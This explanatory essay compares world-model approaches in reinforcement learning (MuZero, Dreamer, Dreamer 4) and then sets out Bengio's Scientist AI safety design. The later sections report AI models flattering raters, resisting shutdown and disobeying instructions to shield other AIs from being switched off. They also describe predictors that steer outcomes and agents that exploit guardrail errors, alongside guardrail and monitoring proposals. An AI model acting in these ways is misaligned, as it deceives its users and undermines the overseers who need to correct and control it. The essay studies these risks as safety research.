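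Now suppose the task changes, so that the television shows a digit from 1 to 4 and the robot must press the matching button. If MuZero's encoder gives all four digits the same hidden state, no controller that works from that state can succeed more than a quarter of the time. MuZero can still learn to represent the digit, but only from the new rewards. Dreamer may already represent it. If so, it needs only a new reward predictor, critic and actor, which it can train in the existing model. This is Bengio's argument for keeping as many factors as possible. But Dreamer can miss a digit that covers only 30 pixels of the screen, since a model could get the broadcast roughly right and still blur the digit, just as the autoencoder in Bengio's textbook failed to reproduce the ping-pong ball.

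### Fifty-seven games and a diamond

An earlier version of the DreamerV3 paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports scores for DreamerV3 and MuZero on 57 Atari games after 200 million frames. For comparison, it also includes PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't learn a world model.

| | PPO | MuZero | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median over 57 games (human player = 100%) | 180% | 693% | 830% |
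| Private Eye | 73 | 100 | 26,432 |
| Freeway | 33 | 0 | 34 |
| Alien | 5,476 | 56,835 | 10,977 |
| Beam Rider | 7,973 | 201,154 | 37,073 |

Dreamer has the higher median and used much less computation, but neither system scores higher on every game. MuZero scored almost nothing on Private Eye and Freeway, where points are rare and a model that learns only from rewards has little to learn from at first. That fits the example of the cup. But PPO did nearly as well as Dreamer on Freeway without a world model, so MuZero's failure there may have more to do with how it explores. Much of MuZero's disadvantage in this comparison may also come from the limit on data, since it had a reported median of about 2,040% with a hundred times as many frames.

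When agents get only two hours of play, the order reverses. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, averaged 190% of the human score on 26 games, and Dreamer averaged 125%, though EfficientZero changed the test conditions, for instance by restarting games early. EfficientZero also added latent prediction, which MuZero lacked, so the most data-efficient member of the MuZero family no longer learns from reward, value and moves alone.

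Dreamer's best-known result is in the video game Minecraft, where a player has to find or make eleven other items before mining a diamond. The agent earned a point for each new item and received no human examples. It found diamonds within 100 million steps in all ten training runs, each on one graphics chip. None of the other methods tested found any. Even at the end of training, the agent got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. The researchers had also made blocks break faster. At normal speed, an untrained agent would have to pick the same one of 25 actions about 400 times in a row to break a piece of wood, which has a chance of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰.

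### Switching off one teacher at a time

Hafner and colleagues tested more directly how much each kind of learning contributes to Dreamer's representation. On 14 tasks, they stopped either the reward and value errors or the reconstruction errors from changing the representation. The actor and critic still learned from reward in both cases. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, while the reward and value signals added a smaller improvement.

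This is good evidence for the transfer claim, because the representation was learned mainly from a target that doesn't depend on the task, yet it worked better for the task. But Dreamer was designed and tuned around reconstruction, so removing it may hurt Dreamer more than its absence hurts a system like MuZero. The result also doesn't show that the target must be pixels. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) reports that versions of Dreamer without reconstruction had consistently done worse on difficult tests until the lab's Dreamer-CDP closed the gap by predicting representations, as a JEPA does.

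### Diamonds from recordings

DreamerV3 collects its own experience and receives rewards from the start. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which comes closer to learning the world first and the task afterwards. It learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game during training.

In the first phase, one network learned to compress and restore video frames, and a second learned to predict the compressed frames from the actions, using the same kind of denoising as a video generator. This phase used no rewards or tasks. In the second phase, the researchers gave the network recordings labelled with one of 20 tasks, such as collecting wood, and trained it to predict the player's actions and the rewards. In the third, the agent practised inside the model. The design prevents the network's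 prediction of the next frame from depending directly on the task, because the model might otherwise learn that a player who is looking for diamonds tends to find them.

In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and got a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 had to use the ordinary mouse and keyboard at normal speed, so its diamond rate is not comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%.

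Agents that only imitated the recorded players did better when they started from the first phase's video model than when they started from Gemma 3 or random weights. The video model also needed few recordings with actions. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it gained 85% of the improvement in predicted frames that it would have gained with actions for every hour on one measure of image quality, and all of it on another. When it received actions only for the game's ordinary landscape, it still gained 76% and 80% on these measures in two other worlds full of lava and black towers, which it had seen only in video without actions.

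This is the closest real example of the change from cup to television, because one model learned without a task and was then used for 20. But all 20 tasks lead towards the diamond, and people had recorded themselves doing them. Hafner and colleagues did not test a task that depended on something the players had ignored, and they did not train a MuZero on the same recordings.

### More accurate and less useful

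Dreamer's world model is trained to predict accurately, but its purpose is to help the agent act well. Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this gap in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and found that higher one-step accuracy did not always come with better control.

Suppose a cup stands in the middle of a table in 99% of the recordings and near the edge in 1%. When the robot pushes the cup, model A's prediction of its new position is off by 1 millimetre in the middle and 50 millimetres near the edge. Model B's prediction is off by 3 millimetres everywhere. A's average error is 1.49 millimetres, about half of B's, but a robot that plans with A will knock cups off the table.

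An agent can make this worse because it looks for the actions with the best predicted results, and some of those results look good only because the model is wrong. This happened with the missing fireballs in Doom. MuZero reduces the mismatch by training its model on the same quantities that its search uses, but only for the task it is learning.

*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) introduces TC-WM, a model built on frozen DINOv2 features, which also describe textures, lighting and background. TC-WM compresses these features and ties part of the result to readings from the robot's joints and gripper. The rest only has to help reconstruct the DINOv2 features. The paper compares TC-WM with DreamerV3, MuZero, DINO-WM and TD-MPC2, another system that plans with compact representations, on recordings from nine simulated environments.

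TC-WM predicted its own representations more accurately than the others in nearly every environment, though several of the others predicted images better on visually complex tasks such as Push-T. At planning, TC-WM roughly matched the best of them on simple tasks, and it was the only method to beat DINO-WM on all three tasks with a seven-jointed arm. When the researchers removed the joint readings from its training for one of these tasks, lifting an object, the predicted images stayed almost as good but the robot succeeded less often. When they instead removed the reconstruction of features, the representation collapsed, and planning failed even though the prediction error was very low.

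These are clear cases of objective mismatch, but they don't show whether Dreamer's or MuZero's approach is better. The recordings had no rewards, so Fu and colleagues switched off MuZero's reward and value predictions and trained it to predict the next representation and the recorded action. They also gave TD-MPC2 a reconstruction loss it normally lacks. Even TC-WM focuses only partly on the task. The 64 numbers trained to track the robot's body explained 59% of the variance in its readings, compared with 53% without that training, while the other 192 numbers explained 68%.

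### A world model inside any general agent

MuZero can ignore the television because it has a single task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals can't ignore the world in this way, however it was trained.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states. The agent can observe every state and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent has at least two actions to choose from. It receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as "reach the table, then touch the cup", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

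Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it does can then estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate improves as the agent fails less often or manages longer goals. If P is 0.8 and the agent does 90% as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.06. For goals of up to 1,001 steps, it is at most 0.02.

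The method infers a probability from an agent's choices between goals. Suppose a robot's grip on a cup holds with a probability of 0.7, which the experimenter does not know. For different values of k, the experimenter offers the robot two goals. It can wave its left arm and then grip the cup successfully at most k times in 100 attempts, or wave its right arm and then succeed more than k times in 100. A perfect agent waves the arm for the goal it is more likely to achieve. The robot waves its right arm for k = 69 and its left for k = 70, so the experimenter can conclude that the probability is about 70 in 100. The robot never has to make the 100 attempts, because its first movement shows which result is more likely.

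An agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals may reveal nothing about the probabilities of what follows each action. They also tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

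*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partly observable worlds and, if δ is below one half, to agents that choose partly at random. It also shows that far fewer kinds of goal are enough.

The guarantee has limits. If an accident has a probability of 0.001, the error with 101-step goals can be almost 0.005, nearly five times as large, so a capable agent may know very little about rare disasters. The theorem shows that the information is in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The recovered model also need not show which of two things that change together causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to know more to cope with a changed environment than to reach new goals in the same one.

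### Two routes to the same model

The theorem weakens the contrast between learning a world model and training for performance. If an agent performs well on enough long tasks, it has a predictive model of its world, even if it was trained only on rewards. Richens and colleagues take this as a reason to build models deliberately, since a capable agent has to learn one anyway. Someone who prefers rewards could reply that an agent trained on enough tasks will learn the model without any separate effort to build one.

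"Enough" is a demanding condition, though, because the theorem guarantees that the robot has a model of the television only if some of its goals depend on what is on the screen. A robot that only reaches for cups can do so perfectly without modeling the broadcast. So a designer who wants the agent to model everything must either reward it for goals that cover everything or train it to predict its observations, which cover a great deal without anyone having to list the goals.

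The theorem does not establish which route takes less experience, so that part of the general-ability claim remains open. Dreamer 4 needed recorded actions for only a small share of its video, and DreamerV3's representation depended mostly on reconstruction, so prediction seems to need less experience to learn most of the model in the worlds tested so far. Those worlds are mainly games and simulators, where a large network has enough capacity to model almost everything on the screen.

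## Bengio's Scientist AI: a world model without goals

Dreamer and MuZero learn a model of the world so that an agent can earn more reward. Yoshua Bengio now wants to build a world model without an agent. He once argued that a network should separate the factors behind its data because they would be useful for many later tasks, but his main reason for wanting a world model today is safety. He thinks an AI that learns only to understand the world, and never to bring about a result in it, would have no goals of its own. He calls the design Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

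Scientist AI is the purest version of the idea that understanding should come before tasks. It is also the least tested, because LawZero had not demonstrated a working system by late 2026.

### Goals that nobody specified

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 post, Bengio blames both stages of today's chatbot training. The people who wrote the pretraining text were pursuing goals, so a network that learns to continue their text also learns how people pursue goals. Reinforcement learning can add more. If the reward is a human rater's approval, flattery often gets a higher reward than the truth, even though no engineer intended this. A system trained to reach goals may also resist being switched off, because staying on helps it reach almost any goal.

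*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an AI's goal can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the reward leaves out something the engineers care about. For example, a robot rewarded for clearing a table might sweep the cups onto the floor. In goal misgeneralisation, the AI learns a different goal that earns the same reward in training. If a robot is rewarded for fetching a cup, and the cup is red in every training session, it may learn to fetch red things, and nobody will notice until it brings a red kettle.

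Bengio suspects that AI models misbehave because of imitation as much as reward. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, he pointed to models that had disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain by reward, but protecting others like oneself is very human. His explanation is plausible, though the example doesn't test it, because the most advanced models are trained by both imitation and reward.

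Bengio is thus objecting to the most successful form of unsupervised learning so far. His LawZero colleagues Fornasiere, Richardson and others make the point more mildly in *The Scientist AI*. They say that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that further training or surrounding software can easily make it so. Bengio instead wants to model the world that led people to write what they wrote.

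### Theories first, answers second

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then uses these theories to answer questions and assigns probabilities to its answers.

This could help with the videos in which the person mostly pushed balls on the rough ramps. Suppose the world model gives a probability of 0.7 to the theory that pushed balls rolled less far because of hidden roughness, and 0.3 to the theory that pushing slows the ball. The inference machine should then answer 0.7 when asked whether a push would make the ball roll further. A network that had only learned the pattern would confidently predict that the ball would roll less far. But both theories fit the videos equally well, so the 0.7 comes entirely from the system's prior assumptions. The system can report this uncertainty,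 but it would need different data to resolve it.

Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping to design more capable AI safely. They also expect it to become safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, and more computation should bring it closer to that solution.

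### What people say and what is true

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which LawZero released in July, turned these ideas into a mathematical argument. The design starts by rewriting the training data. Most sentences become records of who said what, where and when, which the paper calls communication acts. Only direct measurements, outputs of executed programs, and proved statements count as facts. For example, the system trains on the true record that a certain society said "The Earth is flat" in a certain year, never on the bare sentence.

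Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.1 of being true before anyone speaks. A person who discusses the subject asserts it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Then

P(asserted) = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33,

P(true | asserted) = 0.06 / 0.33 ≈ 0.18.

A model of text learns how often people assert a claim. If a third of the texts on a subject assert it, the model will assert it a third of the time when it writes about that subject. When someone asks whether the claim is true, the Scientist AI is meant to report the probability that it is.

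Repetition makes the difference larger. Each independent assertion doubles the odds, because 0.6 is twice 0.3. Five of them raise the probability to 78% and ten to 99%. But if nine of the ten people copied the first, the probability should stay at 18%. So the system also has to work out why people repeat things. In the interview, Bengio gave the example of a large group of people who say the Earth is flat. A good explanation of the group's beliefs accounts for all their statements without making it more probable that the Earth is flat.

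Verified facts are scarce outside mathematics and science, so the system would get little direct training in judging truth. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that whenever the system explains why someone asserted x, it must include "x is true" among the possible causes and give it a probability. The system then learns about unverified facts by treating them as latent variables.

This brings back the problem of identifiability. Suppose a network learned the variable backwards, so that "x is true" really stood for x being false. With a prior of 0.9 and the two assertion probabilities swapped, it would predict every pattern of assertions exactly as well as a network that had the variable the right way round, so no number of assertions of this one claim could reveal the mistake. But after one assertion, it would put the probability that x is true at 82% instead of 18%.

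Bengio and colleagues reply that the words in a claim also appear in measurements, translations, contradictions and deductions, and a variable with its meaning inverted would clash with these. They list this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the system answers paraphrases consistently. This assumption may be the weakest point of the design. When asked after a talk which step might be the hardest, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, named the possibility that the meaning of the latent variables drifts. He had arguments against it but could not completely rule it out.

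The paper specifies what the rewriting must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it on trillions of words. The cautious default, recording a statement as somebody's claim, helps. If the statement is actually a measurement, some information is lost but the system learns nothing false, whereas recording a false claim as fact would make the system certain of it. The rewriting should also give some protection against people who plant false text, because that text would count only as evidence that a certain website said it. The paper acknowledges that this would not stop an attack on the rewriting program, or one that affected the training data systematically.

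### Approximating the posterior

The trained network, called the Predictor, receives a context x and a statement y and returns a probability Q(y|x). Its target is the Bayesian posterior,

Pₙ(y|x) = P₀(y|x, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is the data set of n records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assumed before any data. The prior favours short causal explanations. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for data on such a scale, so training reduces a loss J(Q) that is zero only when Q equals Pₙ on every question. The paper states the properties J must have and leaves its exact form open.

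A second network, the Explainer, helps with harder questions by generating statements that might matter. If the question is whether the ball will stop before the edge of the table, the Explainer might generate "the surface is rough". Suppose the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.5, and gives the ball a 0.9 probability of stopping in time if the surface is rough and 0.2 if it is smooth. The overall probability that the ball stops in time is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. The statements are in ordinary language, so people can read them and look for a step that makes no sense.

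Honesty here means that the answers depend only on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and not on the effects the answers would have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. Bengio and colleagues worry most about unjustified confidence, such as an answer above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. They prove that such cases become vanishingly rare as training continues. The proof takes only a few lines because they assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask.

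This does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a network's answers to include what it has worked out internally. Bengio accepts that the Predictor's answers may leave some of this out. He thinks it is enough for safety if people can trust its confident answers and treat "unknown" as a reason for caution.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A Predictor could be accurate and still steer the world. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance that it moves up is whatever the Predictor has just forecast, provided the forecast is between ¼ and ¾, so every forecast in that range is correct. By forecasting ¾ whenever the number is below 5 and ¼ whenever it is above, a Predictor could keep the number near 5 without making an error.

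The paper calls its safeguard consequence-invariant training. The loss, the weight updates, and the choice of which version to keep may not depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those effects, but training does not reward it for causing them. Observations made after its release can be used only in a later training run, as ordinary records. The rule seems to forbid more than reinforcement learning, since a company that kept whichever version led to the best results for its customers would also be selecting by consequences.

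The formal definition uses symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior and someone swaps them, training must treat the swapped Predictor exactly as it treated the original. In the example, up and down are mirror images, and a perfectly symmetrical Predictor satisfies

Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z).

The Predictor that steers towards 5 breaks this symmetry rule, because it forecasts ¾ at both 3 and −3. A Predictor that steers towards 0 obeys the rule, since 0 is its own mirror image, so the rule doesn't exclude it. The paper acknowledges this gap. It requires symmetry only of the training process, because a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors.

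Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, so more than one forecast could come true, and someone still has to choose which to publish. For example, a forecast that a bank has a 5% chance of failing could be correct because it keeps customers calm, while a forecast of 80% could be correct because it starts a run on the bank. The 2025 paper proposed asking about an imagined world in which the AI's answer has no effect, but Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating such counterfactual questions is an open problem. In the 2026 design, the Predictor uses the do-notation for interventions to estimate what would follow from publishing each forecast. The Scaffold, ordinary program code around the Predictor, then chooses a forecast by written criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm, so people can inspect this decision about the world.

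### The safety bound

Before the Scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm compared with saying nothing. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)).) If the estimated increase reaches a threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a fixed amount over the whole period of use.

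The main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a Predictor. Imagine a huge number of networks with random starting weights, sorted into narrow bands by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. Then, at every point in training, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. If R were 10⁻²⁰ and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most 10⁻¹⁷.

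The proof is a simple average over the bands, and the paper describes the theorem as algebraic once its main condition is granted. The result depends on whether R and C are small, and nobody can calculate either.

They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the 2025 talk, Bengio illustrated this with Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a win takes about 100 such moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. The 2026 paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 dangerous moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

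But a neural network's errors are not independent, since the same weights produce all its answers. If 1% of Predictors had a single flaw that made them underrate the danger of flattery everywhere, the share would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues correctly say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, but this leaves R without an estimate.

C raises a different difficulty, because training can find very rare networks even when it does not reward results. The taxi network of Vafa and colleagues learned to find shortest routes, which a random network would almost never do, although its training scored only the next direction. It learned this from routes that were already purposeful. The Scientist AI's data also record much purposeful behaviour, but the AI is trained to explain that behaviour rather than continue it. A dangerous Predictor would also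 have to depart from the posterior on questions about harm, which the loss penalises. These are good reasons to expect a smaller C than for an imitator, but they do not rule out an accidental link between danger and whatever helps a network predict well.

The paper suggests testing the claim by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. The paper also gives a weaker result for readers who doubt the condition on C. With unlimited computation, the Predictor becomes the posterior itself, and no bound on C is needed.

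Both results assume that the posterior is safe to use behind the guardrail. Checking answers one at a time does not establish this. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10. This multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into one of about 2%.

The theorem covers only hidden goals in a single Predictor. It does not cover misuse by people, errors caused by too little data or computation, or hazards that the data give no reason to expect. It also does not cover deliberately corrupted data, interacting Predictors, or agents built on top of a Predictor. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), repeats several of these limits but also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the Predictor's training, but the guardrail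 still involves a trade-off, because a stricter threshold will also block more of the useful answers.

### Turning the Predictor into an agent

An honest predictor can become an agent with little extra code. A program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carries out the one most likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that a general enough agent contains a predictive model, and in this program the predictive model makes up most of the agent. Bengio and colleagues note that anyone could also get an ordinary language model, which imitates people, by querying the predictor for the probability of each next word. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore let the public ask only about facts, not about what a particular kind of person would do.

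In the April interview, Wiblin said he had thought the core of the proposal was that the system was not an agent. Bengio replied that the design is more compatible with agency than he had conveyed, and that his way of communicating it "could have been better". The guardrail for other companies' agents is now only the first step of his plan. Companies want agents, so he also intends to build one from the same honest Predictor, with the same kind of guarantee.

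Harmful plans are harder to block when an agent proposes them, because it searches for plans that score well. Suppose the agent considers 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful, and the guardrail wrongly accepts 1% of the harmful ones. A plan picked at random has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being both harmful and accepted. But the guardrail will accept about one harmful plan in total, and if harmful shortcuts achieve the goal best, the agent will choose that plan. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller similarly exploited errors in its model.

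Bengio proposes two safeguards. The system would estimate how far to trust its own probabilities and reject plans it is unsure about. A single network would also both choose actions and judge harm, so that engineers could prevent it from being trained to choose actions that exploit errors in its judgments of harm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics also applies to such an agent, but the July paper does not prove this, and LawZero describes agents as a subject of current research.

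### Usefulness, cost and time

A system that never acts may learn more slowly than one that can run experiments, and companies may prefer an agent that gets things done. Bengio and colleagues answer that the complete system can search databases, run programs and use other tools, as long as the Scaffold controls these steps and the Predictor is never rewarded for their effects. Bengio also thinks that learning what is true might make the system more capable than its rivals. Wiblin doubted this in the interview because, if it were true, companies would be investing in the approach. Bengio replied that they didn't yet understand it, since he had not published the mathematics, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their current methods. Settling the disagreement would require comparing two systems of similar size.

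Bengio expects each model to cost about the same as a conventional one, because it could use the same kinds of network and the same raw text. A guardrail as capable as the agent it monitors would roughly double the computation, though he thinks a specialised one could be smaller. A full agent would need as much computation as the leading models. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a system on that scale would cost billions. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as on paper, or expect it to arrive too late to matter. On timing, Bengio replies that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies the attempt, which supports funding the work but isn't evidence that it will succeed.

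The first prototypes will provide little evidence about the theorem. In April Bengio agreed that LawZero planned to build a "scrappy" early version, and said that the mathematics would probably not apply to it. One way to build such a version with little compute is to fine-tune an existing language model on the rewritten data. The full design excludes existing language models because they have already learned to imitate people. A fine-tuned version could still show whether the rewriting makes a model more honest without making it less capable, and Bengio considers such small demonstrations necessary to convince companies and governments.

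The July paper reports no experiments with a trained Scientist AI and leaves tests of its assumptions to future work. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates the harm from other AI systems' actions and blocks actions that are too risky.
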